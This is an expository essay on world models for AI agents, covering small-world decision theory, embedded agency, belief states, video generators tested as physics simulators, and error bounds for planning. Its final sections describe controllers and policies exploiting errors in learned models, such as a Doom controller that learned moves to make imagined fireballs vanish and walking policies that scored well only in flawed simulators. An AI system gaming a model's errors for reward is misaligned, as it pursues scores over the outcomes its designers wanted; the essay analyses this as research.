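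Savage called a problem like this a small world. Its two states ignore nearly everything about the kitchen, and each stands for a huge number of states of what he called the grand world, which includes everything that matters to the person. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) quotes part of a passage in which Savage wrote that a person can "look before he leaps" when the world is small enough. Applying the proverb to a whole life would mean comparing every possible plan for the rest of it, which he found ridiculous. He thought people could not even plan a picnic or play chess this way. The only obstacle in chess is the amount of calculation, since its states are all known in advance, but someone planning a picnic also has no list of the states.

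Savage had doubts about his solution, which was to apply the theory only to small worlds. He could not state criteria for choosing a small world and suspected it was a matter of judgement and experience. He also saw that a person could follow all the theory's rules within a small world and still reach probabilities that a more detailed description would not support.

An agent that reasons perfectly can still be wrong if the true state is not on its list. The tea robot's list had two states, a kettle with enough water and an empty one. But people sometimes leave vinegar in a kettle to remove limescale. A kettle full of vinegar is heavy, so lifting it makes the robot more confident that it contains water. No further evidence can correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the probability a state already has, and an unlisted state has a probability of zero.

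The designer could add an entry for "something else" and give it a probability of 5 per cent. But to compare plans, the robot has to predict what each would do in that case, and it can't do so from an entry with no description. The robot could instead follow a simple rule, such as asking the person in the kitchen whenever its observations fit none of the listed states well. This is sensible, but it leaves the list incomplete.

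Leung, an economist, argues that a short list can even be the best choice. In his mathematical model, a person tries to work out which of N possible states is true, using a memory with only M settings. Each round, the person guesses, receives a noisy signal, and moves to another memory setting. When N is small relative to M, the guesses are nearly as good as those of a perfect Bayesian with unlimited memory. When N is large relative to M, the best strategy can be to ignore some states completely, especially unlikely ones and those that produce weak evidence. If the signals are noisy enough, ignoring some states can be best even when all states are equally likely.

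On this account, a robot with limited memory may do better if it ignores vinegar. But Leung's strategy is optimal given all N states and their probabilities, which are fixed before the first round. His result explains why an agent might ignore a possibility that its designer knows about, but it doesn't help with possibilities the designer never thought of.

### An agent inside the world it models

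Even a designer who could list everything would have to fit the list into the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only through a screen and acts on only through a controller, and he can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy is "playing real life". She is part of the environment she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

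Suppose the robot's memory holds k bits. Because the robot is in the kitchen, the state of the kitchen includes those k bits and at least one more, such as whether the kettle is on. Describing an arbitrary state of the kitchen therefore takes more than k bits, which is more than the robot can store. In practice it takes far more. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and storing one bit about each would take roughly four trillion one-terabyte drives.

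This applies to the tea robot because its arm, battery and decisions affect what happens to the cup. A chess computer is also part of the physical world, but this does not apply to it because the state of a chess game does not include the computer.

*Embedded World-Models*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also describes a problem that more memory would not solve, which is that a prediction can change the thing it predicts. If builders will look at a map of an unfinished road and then build the road somewhere else, no map of its route can be right. In the kitchen, the robot might announce that it will use the blue cup, and the person who asked for the tea might then take that cup away.

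The same chapter concedes that an agent smaller than the world might still know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, since these might have a short description, but be unable to calculate most of what follows from them. In one sense this agent would have the right model, like a chess player who knows the rules but can't search to the end of the game. The robot is unlikely to be in this position. It did not see the beginning of the universe, and to work out from first principles whether there is milk in the fridge, it would have to calculate everything that has happened since.

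An agent with no correct hypothesis can still predict well. If it updates by Bayes' rule, its total prediction error is never much worse than that of its best hypothesis. If that hypothesis started with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the agent's total extra error, measured as log loss, is at most log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits, no matter how long the agent runs. This guarantee covers only predictions of what the agent will observe. MIRI warns that the agent may still estimate hidden quantities badly and fail to identify causes, which a planner needs to know to choose an action.

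### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's 2024 paper "The Big World Hypothesis" draws a practical conclusion from this difference in size. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarises an earlier talk on the hypothesis, which holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. More training will not fix this, because the agent lacks the capacity to store that policy. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says it is obvious that the world is more complex than any agent, because the world contains many other agents. For example, a person's next request for tea depends on what is going on in that person's mind.

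Sutton and Javed conclude that an agent should never stop learning. The agent's approximation can be good only for the part of the world the agent is in, so it has to change when the agent moves on. A robot that has spent a year in one kitchen would use its limited memory for that kitchen's sticking door and slow kettle, and replace some of this knowledge when the family moved house. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the design problem as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information.

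They also suggest a way to tell big worlds from small ones. In a big world, the agent's performance keeps improving substantially as its capacity grows, while in a small world the improvement stops once the agent has room for the whole solution. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 positions that can occur in play, so a player that has stored the best move for each gains nothing from more memory.

One of the interviewers objected that self-driving cars learn largely in simulators and then work on real roads. Javed answered that teams of engineers built those simulators and fixed them whenever they didn't match the road, and he asked why the agent couldn't do that job. He and Sutton have an interest in the answer because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. His reply shows that somebody has to keep correcting a simulator. By answering this way, he also concedes that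 an incomplete simulator, with enough correction, can be good enough for driving, which is harder than making tea.

### Agents inside the Game of Life

The hypothesis is informal, and researchers usually study it by artificially limiting the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, wanted the limit to follow from the agent's position inside the world. They define a "universal-local environment", which is universal because its dynamics can carry out any computation that a computer can, and local because each small part changes by the same rule, based only on the parts near it.

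Their example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on an infinite grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. People have built working computers out of patterns of these cells. An agent could in principle be such a pattern, a finite patch of the grid with some cells for input, some for output and some for memory.

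Locality makes the near future easier to predict than the far future. To be certain of one cell's state one step ahead, an agent needs to know a 3 × 3 square of cells. Two steps ahead, it needs a 5 × 5 square, and k steps ahead it needs (2k + 1)² cells, which is 40,401 cells for a hundred steps. However large the patch of cells that makes up the agent, an exact prediction far enough ahead can depend on more cells than the agent can store.

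Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind can observe only part of its world if its input cells are its only contact with the rest of the grid. They also prove that its capacity is finite, so it can never produce some patterns of behaviour. For example, a three-bit memory has eight settings, so without new input it must return to an earlier setting within eight steps and repeat itself from then on. The agent also cannot observe details smaller than its input cells, and the world may take many steps while the agent takes one.

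Their main theorems concern an agent with an unusual goal, which they call interactivity. The measure uses K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

The score is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. An agent that does the same thing forever scores low, and so does one that acts at random. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest achievable score rises with the agent's capacity C and lies between a fixed fraction of C and C itself, give or take a constant. They also argue that an agent trying to maximise a practical version of this score does worse if it stops learning, whatever its capacity.

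However, the tea robot's goal is a cup of tea, and these theorems don't show that making tea requires a high score. They show that some patterns of behaviour are out of reach, but not that any of those patterns is useful. The experiment doesn't settle this either, because it had no outside environment and the agents observed only their own actions. Purely linear networks maintained their score, while standard non-linear networks did not. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn other goals of equal or lower complexity, but they have not tested this.

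### Lawful worlds and simple solutions

A world can be much larger than an agent and still be easy to summarise. Water boils at about the same temperature in every kitchen in a town, so one rule covers them all. The most optimistic version of this view is the platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that deep neural networks will continue to converge on a shared statistical model of reality. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) places this hypothesis and the big world hypothesis at opposite ends of a scale of how accurately anyone could simulate the world.

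The two hypotheses conflict less than this suggests. Networks could converge on the same account of how kettles work without any of them representing whether this kettle has vinegar in it. Regularities help an agent approximate the transition function, but the state of a particular kitchen consists largely of facts that cannot be derived from general laws. Convergence would not prove accuracy, because networks that learn from similar data can share the same gaps.

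A stronger objection is that a complicated world may still allow a simple solution. Many electric kettles switch themselves off with a strip made of two metals, which bends when steam heats it and breaks the circuit. The strip works in millions of different kitchens without a model of any of them. Javed and Sutton claim only that the agent is too small for "many problems", so their hypothesis allows for exceptions like this one. *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, uses a theorem to address the separate question of how much an agent must learn about its world to handle a wide range of goals.

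### Tea without a complete model

The strongest reply to the whole argument is that people make tea every day with incomplete models. None of them could list all the conditions under which a kettle boils, and each person is too small a part of the world to model all of it. They still plan, often in kitchens they have never seen before, and usually get their tea, so an incomplete model does not by itself make planning fail.

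People manage without a complete model partly by checking as they go. Someone who doesn't know whether the kettle is full lifts it, and someone who hears no sound after pressing the switch looks at the plug. They can also ask where the cups are. Manufacturers have made the job easier with standard sockets and a cut-out that protects an empty kettle, so overlooking a condition seldom does much damage and usually wastes only a few minutes and a tea bag.

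The reply does not show that every incomplete model is good enough. A person who has used only stove-top kettles might put an electric one on a gas flame, and checking afterwards would not save its plastic base. Their model is as complete as it was the day before, when they used it to make good tea on another stove. The plan fails this time because the model leaves out the one difference between the kettles that decides the result, and because the kettle is damaged before the person can notice and try something else.

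## Predicting what a camera shows versus knowing what is there

Two identical steel kettles stand on a kitchen counter, one full and one empty. They look the same in a photograph, however sharp the camera. As long as nobody touches them, a model can always predict the camera's next image correctly without containing any information about which kettle to pour from.

Engineers now use video generators as world models for robots, so it matters whether a network trained to predict images also learns to represent what the images don't show.

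### Belief states

An environment is partially observable if the agent's observations don't reveal the full state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* uses the standard mathematical description, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP has states, actions, a transition function, a reward and an observation model, O(o | s), which gives the probability of observation o in state s. In the example of the two kettles, the observation model gives each camera image the same probability whichever kettle is full.

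An agent that can't see the state can keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state and changes with every observation. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one kettle is full and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. It lifts the left kettle, which feels heavy. As in the earlier example, a full kettle feels heavy nine times in ten and an empty one once in ten. Bayes' rule gives

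P(left is full | heavy) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The probability that the right kettle is empty also rises to 0.9, although the robot hasn't touched it.

The belief also has to allow for changes that the robot doesn't see. If the robot turns to the cupboard, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone swaps the kettles behind it, the probability that the left one is full falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The general rule combines both steps:

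new belief in s′ ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition function. The robot then uses the observation model to give more weight to states that fit what it has sensed, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

After the robot puts the kettle down, the camera image is the same as before the lift, but the robot's belief has changed. A policy that uses only the current image can't use what the lift revealed. An exact belief over every possible state of a kitchen would be far too large to store, so practical systems approximate it, for example with a sample of likely states or a neural network's memory.

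### How a video model learns

An action-conditioned video model takes recent images and a planned action, and generates the images that should follow. Engineers train it on video paired with a record of the robot's movements. In a common design, an encoder compresses each clip into a smaller set of numbers. The engineers add random noise to the part that represents the later frames, and the network learns to remove the noise using the opening frames and the recorded movements. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, which produces one possible continuation.

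Many video generators take a written prompt instead of the robot's movements. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* points out that this makes their output hard to interpret. If an apple falls in the video, the network may have learned how apples move, or the prompt may have described the fall.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, give a formal account of what such a network would have to learn. The world has hidden variables z, such as positions and velocities, which change by a fixed law F. A rendering function R turns them into an image I:

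zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + δF(zₜ), Iₜ = R(zₜ)

Here δ is the time between frames. The training loss is −log p(later frames | opening frames), so it depends only on the images. If R turns two different states into the same image, confusing them doesn't increase the loss until the difference becomes visible. A kettle takes a few minutes to boil, so a full kettle and an empty one may look the same throughout a ten-second clip that starts when someone presses the switch.

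### Physics tests of generated video

Kang and colleagues tested networks of this kind in a simulated two-dimensional world, where they knew the true position and velocity of every object. They trained the networks from scratch on up to three million videos of balls rolling, colliding or falling. Each network received three frames, enough to determine the balls' velocities, and generated the rest of the video. A program then measured the velocities in the generated frames.

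In the rolling task, one network's average error was 0.012 for balls whose sizes and speeds were within the range of the training data. This was nearly perfect, since the measuring program itself had an error of 0.010. Outside that range, the network's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help. A smaller network's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after three million.

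The mistakes resembled the training examples. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a network could make a slow ball reverse direction after the first few frames. After training on red balls and blue squares, it could turn a red square into a ball. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalisation, in which the network imitates the closest training example instead of applying a general law.

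More varied data did help in another of their experiments. They made videos with four objects chosen from eight types, and tested the networks on combinations missing from the training videos. Raising the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60 cut the share of physically implausible videos from 67 to 10 per cent. These networks were tiny by today's standards, and commercial generators train on much more varied video. The experiment still shows that a network can produce almost perfect frames in familiar conditions without having learned the physical law behind them.

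The best-known test with real objects is Physics-IQ. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 physical experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A video model received the first three seconds, or only the last frame of those three seconds, and generated the next five. The score is based on how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move, and in its pixels. A score of 100 means the two match as closely as two real recordings of the same experiment.

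The best of eight systems, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, could pick Sora's video from a pair only 55.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Similarly, when Runway Gen 3 generated a video of a burning match touching water, each frame looked real, but a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it.

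Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but eight systems are too few to rule out a correlation. Sora added cuts between shots against instructions, and cuts lower the physical accuracy score even if the physics is right.

Those systems are now old, and the benchmark has flaws. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in the recordings of 59. With these problems corrected and a new scoring formula in use, six newer models scored between 25 and 35. With the original prompts and formula, the best average score for a model that starts from a single image rose from 22.8 in the first study to 35.4.

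The audit also shows that the scores can be unstable. On the original test, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 but averaged 12.7 in April 2026. Better prompts alone doubled the April score to 25.3, mainly by reducing unwanted camera movement. Small differences between models on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence of which has learned more physics.

A more basic limitation is that Physics-IQ tries to avoid hidden information. Rädsch and colleagues want a person who sees the prompt and the first frame to be able to predict the outcome confidently. In one scene, a tennis ball rolls towards a rubber duck, but the original prompt gave no clue to its speed, and in one model's video the ball stopped before reaching the duck. The new prompt states that the ball hits the duck. This makes the physics test fairer, but a fair prompt for the two kettles would have to reveal which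 one is full. The scoring also compares each generated video with only one real outcome, so, as the audit acknowledges, it can penalise a different outcome that was equally possible given the first frame.

Even so, the original study contains some evidence about hidden variables. VideoPoet scored 29.5 with several frames and 20.3 with one, and Google's Lumiere scored 23.0 and 19.0. A single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so part of the gap between these models and reality came from missing information.

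### Testing for the underlying structure

A network can make correct predictions without representing the structure that produced its data. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for this in networks trained on directions for taxi rides in New York. Two routes that end at the same junction allow the same onward journeys, so a network that has learned the street map should predict the same onward journeys after either route. The turns the networks predicted were almost always legal. But the map implied by their predictions contained streets that don't exist, and their routes often failed when the researchers forced a detour.

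That test looked at one fixed task, whereas people adapt large pre-trained networks to many new ones. The follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), therefore tests how a network learns new tasks. The researchers first specify the states they think the network should have learned. They then create many small artificial datasets in which the correct answer depends only on the state, train the network briefly on each, and examine its answers to new inputs. If the network has learned the proposed states, it should tend to give the same answer to inputs that share a state. Networks trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits well but did not apply Newton's mechanics when adapted to related problems.

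For the kettle, the researchers could use two videos. In one, somebody fills the kettle and then moves it to the counter. In the other, somebody moves it to the counter and fills it there with a jug. The videos look quite different, but both end with a full kettle in the same place. A network that represents the water level, after learning from a few examples that one of these kettles is ready to boil, should tend to predict that the other is too.

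The method works only if the researchers can say which histories lead to the same state. They can do this for a street map or an orbit, and could do it for a single variable in a kitchen, such as the water level, but nobody can do it for the whole kitchen. A network's failure is also hard to interpret, because the network might contain the right information but not rely on it when it learns a new task.

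### Closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, a model predicts a fixed recording. In a closed-loop test, an agent uses the model's predictions to choose actions, and each action affects what the agent sees next. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes closed-loop tests as closer to what a robot needs, because small prediction errors can build up over many actions until the agent loses control. It cites WorldArena, a 2026 benchmark that also scores models on practical uses such as planning, as further evidence of a gap between how realistic a model's predictions look and how useful they are.

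*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of video and image generators in the same role on four simulated tasks. An agent planned much as in model predictive control, and the generator supplied images of each plan's predicted outcome. The table compares an agent built on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, with the best result in the paper's main comparison when a generator was added to that agent.

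| Task | Agent alone | With the best generator |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answer questions after exploring (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Move objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The generators helped most when the agent had to predict how a room would look from somewhere else, and least with the robot arm, the task most like making tea. That task had only 200 trials, so the improvement amounts to four extra successes, and five generators used without extra training gave no improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is much harder to model than a change of viewpoint.

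Image quality did not predict success in these tests. Controllability, meaning how closely the movement in the generated images matched the action the agent had specified, mattered more. Further training on video paired with actions also helped, raising one model's (Wan 2.1) success at finding a place from 38.2 to 45.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of training more effective than switching to a newer generator.

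When a kettle is partly hidden, a generator can draw its back because most kettles have similar backs, and this may help the robot recognise it. But the drawing isn't a new observation. If the generator draws water inside the left kettle, the robot knows no more about that kettle than it did before.

A closed-loop score also depends on more than the world model. When Zhang and colleagues gave the arm a weaker controller, it succeeded 24.0 per cent of the time without a generator and 44.7 per cent with the best generator. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues more generally that success requires exploration, a well-specified reward and good search, so errors in the predicted dynamics don't explain every failure.

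### The FLUX case study

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate predicting observations from tracking states. It argues that a language model learns which words tend to follow other words, whereas a world model learns how one state leads to another. To compare the two, it introduces a game called FLUX, which starts with the row 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. On each turn a player doubles one number or halves it, rounding down, and any number that reaches zero disappears. One player, the Shrinker, wins if only one number is left. The other, the Amplifier, wins if the total exceeds 20. If neither has won by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain; otherwise the Amplifier does.

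A language model translated the written rules into a simulator, and a learning program practised in it for 30,000 games. The program then played 600 games against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the rules in English and chose their moves directly. It won 79 per cent of the games, and the language models won 11 per cent. Alaswad and colleagues attribute the rest to invalid moves, some of which referred to numbers that had already disappeared. They interpret these as a failure to keep track of the state.

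The paper describes the result as an illustration only, because it comes from a single simplified game in which nothing is hidden. That limitation is more serious than the paper suggests. The language models saw the current row of numbers before every move and never had to remember or infer it, so the experiment can't show what happens when two states look the same. The comparison was also uneven, because only the winning program had practised, over thousands of games. In half the games the language models played the Shrinker, a role in which even the trained program lost every game against its trained opponent. All three language models are also old. The result is good evidence that practice in an exact simulator helps, but weak evidence about whether predictors can track hidden states.

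### What longer recordings, touch and actions add

Defenders of video prediction argue that a network must represent the world to predict video well. In Motamed and colleagues' account of the argument, nobody can reliably predict the next frame without knowing how objects move, that they fall, and what juice does to water. They expect that prediction alone could lead to much better models of physics, but accept that a correct prediction doesn't guarantee understanding.

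The argument gets stronger as the recording gets longer. If a clip starts when someone fills the left kettle and ends when it boils, the network can predict the steam only if it retains some information about the water. The middle of the clip may show two kettles that look identical, but the network has to treat them differently to predict the end. A force sensor in the robot's wrist would distinguish the kettles sooner, as soon as the robot lifted one. The Shanghai team similarly argues that a world model should handle every kind of sensor, including those that report at different rates.

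The benefit to the network may still be small. Suppose a clip includes the lift and continues until the left kettle either boils or cuts out. A network that ignores the lift can only give boiling a probability of 0.5, for an average log loss of 1 bit. One that uses the lift can give a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, which reduces the average loss to about 0.47 bits. Remembering the lift therefore reduces the loss by about half a bit per clip, while the brightness of a single pixel can take eight bits to record. A network with limited capacity could improve its overall score more by learning to draw the tiles.

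Recorded actions can also mislead a network. If the people in the recordings always checked for water before switching on the kettle, steam would follow almost every time. A network could then predict steam from an empty kettle, because it never saw anyone switch one on. Alaswad and colleagues argue more generally that a world model trained only on passive observation may learn correlations that fail when an agent acts. More recordings of careful people would not help much. The robot would have to try actions itself, including some that a person who knew the water level would avoid.

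The survey *World Models* says it is still an open question whether passive video is enough. Results from *World-in-World* support training on actions, but they don't show that current models can remember hidden facts for long. Zhang and colleagues report that the models could simulate short-term changes but struggled over longer periods. Giving them a full panorama instead of a forward view did not consistently help.

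### Evidence that separates the two

*WorldFoundry* (2026) proposes that a video generator counts as a world model only if it keeps a persistent state, changes its predictions in response to interventions, and revises the state when new observations arrive. A belief state does all three, so the two kettles can serve as a test.

Researchers could prepare two videos that end with the same image of two closed kettles. In one, a person has filled the left kettle, and in the other, the right. The model would then predict what happens when the robot tips the left kettle over a cup. A model that uses only the final image has to give the same answer both times, so it can't score above 50 per cent. A higher score would show that the model had kept information from the earlier frames. To test whether it revises that information, the researchers could add a force reading showing that the supposedly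 full kettle is light. The model should then predict less water from that kettle and, if it represents exactly one kettle as full, more from the other.

A model can produce realistic images and accurate short clips without distinguishing the kettles, so neither can settle the question. A closed-loop test can show whether the model helps a robot make tea, but researchers also need to find out why an attempt failed. In a simulator, they can replace the model's predictions with the true outcomes and leave the rest of the robot unchanged. If the robot then succeeds, its world model was at fault. If it still spills the tea, the fault lies at least partly in its planning or its control of the arm.

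## How an incomplete model changes what an agent does

A robot with an incomplete world model can go wrong in three ways. Small prediction errors add up over a long plan. The search for a high score favours plans that the model scores too highly. And the planner doesn't account for harm to anything that its model or goal leaves out.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that for every state and action, the model puts at most a fraction ε of its probability on the wrong next states. The robot simulates H steps with the model and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each step.

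After one step, the predicted and real distributions over states differ by at most ε. The second prediction starts from the first, so it inherits that error and can add another ε. After t steps the gap is at most tε. Since no reward is larger than 1, the expected reward at step t is also wrong by at most tε, and the error in the predicted total is at most

ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.01 and H = 50, this allows an error of 12.75 out of a possible 50. Doubling the rollout to 100 steps roughly quadruples the allowed error, to 50.5 out of 100. Results of this kind are called simulation lemmas. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the first to a 2002 paper, which also found that the error grows with the square of the planning horizon.

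*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this way of counting overstates the error, because probability that has already gone to the wrong state can't go wrong a second time. If at least 99 per cent of the correct probability survives each step, at least 0.99ᵗ survives t steps, so the error at step t is at most 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Over 50 steps this adds up to 10.9 instead of 12.75. The difference matters more for long rollouts. At 200 steps the simple formula gives a bound of 201, which is useless because the error can't exceed 200, while the tighter formula gives about 114.

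Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches their bound, so no general bound can be lower. In the real world, the agent stays in a good state for ever and collects a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a probability ε at each step of slipping into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. For the tea robot, the equivalent would be a model that gives it a 1 per cent chance at every step of dropping the kettle and never being able to pick it up again, although the real robot never drops it. Every error in such a model lowers the predicted reward by as much as possible, and does so for all later steps.

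Most errors in a kitchen are milder. If the model places the kettle a centimetre too far left, the rim of the base may still guide it into position, and a wrong prediction about a spoon may not affect the task at all. The bound also uses the error for the worst state and action, ε, and the robot may never go near them. Relying on the worst case makes the bound hard to use, because nobody can measure that error from a sample of recordings. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on recorded data, but this version needs an extra term for how far the robot's new behaviour departs from the recorded behaviour.

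An error is more likely to change the robot's choice when the options have similar scores. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a planner still picks the best plan if that plan's true score exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the largest error in any plan's score. In the first kettle example, the robot preferred pressing the switch, at 86 per cent, to going to the sink, at 80 per cent. By the same reasoning, that preference is certain to be right only if each figure is off by less than three percentage points. When the reward comes at the end of a plan, the error over H steps can reach Hε, so with ε = 0.01 the guarantee covers only plans of one or two steps.

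Measured errors in learned models grow with the length of the rollout, though not always at the worst-case rate. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for robot arms inside a video model. On a standard scale of visible difference between images, the model's error about doubled when the rollout length quadrupled, from 0.047 at 128 frames to 0.091 at 512.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) found a case where the growth was much worse. The audit examined a neural network that predicts the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and measured the network's skill as its advantage over a forecast of no change. When Singh set the smallest 30 per cent of the weights to zero, the network kept 90 per cent of its skill one step ahead but only 39 per cent at 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. At 368 steps it did worse than the forecast of no change.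 Singh worked alone, mostly on a 2017 laptop, and used only simulated data.

### Shorter rollouts

An agent can limit the accumulated error by imagining fewer steps before starting again from a real observation. With ε = 0.01, the error over a ten-step rollout is at most 0.55. Five such rollouts, each starting from the true state, have a total error of at most 2.75, compared with 12.75 for one rollout of fifty steps.

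The planner can't score anything that happens after the rollout ends. For example, a ten-second rollout ends with cold water whether or not the robot has pressed the kettle's switch. The designer therefore has to supply an estimate of how promising the final state is, as AlphaZero's network did for chess positions, and that estimate can be wrong too.

Engineers can also train the model on its own predictions, so that it learns to handle its own errors. The network Singh audited trains this way, on eight-step rollouts. Singh compared this with ordinary one-step training on ten recorded episodes, holding out each in turn. Training on rollouts gave smaller errors at 368 steps in all ten episodes, but one-step training was more accurate one step ahead, so an engineer who tested only the next step would have chosen the method that was worse at long predictions.

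Jiang and colleagues kept some rollouts short by starting them near decisive moments, such as the point where the current policy had fumbled a grasp, so the video model didn't have to predict the whole approach first. This requires recordings of those moments, including the failures. Their system also used a more stable video model and updated it with new recordings partway through training.

On a Franka arm, the new system raised average success over three tasks from 51 to 80 per cent. An earlier system that also trained policies in a video model, but without these precautions, reached 64.5 per cent from the same starting point. On an AgileX arm, which Jiang and colleagues describe as noisier, success rose from 15.5 per cent to 18.9 with the earlier system and 28.9 with the new one. With 30 trials per task, the larger differences are convincing, but this comparison can't show how much of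 the gain came from the shorter rollouts.

### Plans that exploit the model's errors

A model can be right about nearly every plan and still lead the planner to a bad one. Suppose the robot scores 1,000 plans for getting water into the kettle. Ten would work, and the model gives each of those 0.9. It correctly gives low scores to 985 others. The remaining five skip opening the lid, so the model gives them 0.95. It predicts that water poured over the closed lid will end up inside, because the lid was open whenever anyone poured in the training recordings. The model is right about 99.5 per cent of the plans, but the planner picks one of the five it is wrong about. Searching more plans would make this more likely, since the planner would have more chances to find such a plan.

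The best-known case comes from *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that shares its title with the 2026 survey. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside the game as the second network predicted it, and tested it in the real game.

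In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting. When a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in Doom. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game less predictable, using a setting called temperature that controls how much randomness goes into each predicted step. They trained controllers at five temperatures and averaged their scores over 100 real games. The figures after the ± signs show how much scores varied.

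| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller nearly always survived to the end of the imagined game but did no better than random play in the real one. At 1.15, it scored lower in the imagined game but more than five times higher in the real one. At 1.30, the imagined game was so erratic that the controller learned less from it. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the temperature as a trade-off between realism and exploitability. A designer has to find the right setting by testing in the real environment.

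The vanishing fireballs are clearer evidence of exploitation than the top row of the table, because the controller's own movements triggered the error. In the top row, at a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never shot, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to exploit or learn. The controller was also unusually well placed to find exploitable errors because its input included the predicting network's internal memory, which no player of Doom can see.

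### The same failure in robot simulators

Singh's audit reports a recent result similar to the Doom one. Singh rebuilt the ANYmal simulator using about 8,000 recorded steps of walking and trained policies in three of the rebuilt copies. Their imagined scores were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, while a policy trained in the original developers' simulator scored 2.07. Singh then ran all four in a separate physics program. The three higher-scoring policies fell in every episode. The fourth fell in 10 per cent, although later policies from the same simulator fell more often.

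Much of this is because the recordings contain no falls, so the rebuilt simulators had no example of one to learn from. At most 0.2 per cent of their imagined episodes ended in a fall, while the same policies fell every time in the physics program. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were also about seven times further from the training data than those of the developers' own walking policy.

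Video models make similar mistakes about grasping. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted videos of two-armed robots with the outcomes in a physics simulator, using 240 action sequences from four policies. Earlier video models often showed a completed task after a grasp that had failed in the simulator, and they overestimated success most for the weakest policies. A policy trained in a model with this bias can receive a reward for a failed grasp. The paper's own model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

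Ordinary accuracy tests can miss these errors because they use recordings that were not selected for high scores. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends testing a simulator by letting a policy optimise against it, then checking whether the policy has found impossible contacts or loopholes in the reward.

### Ensembles and fresh data

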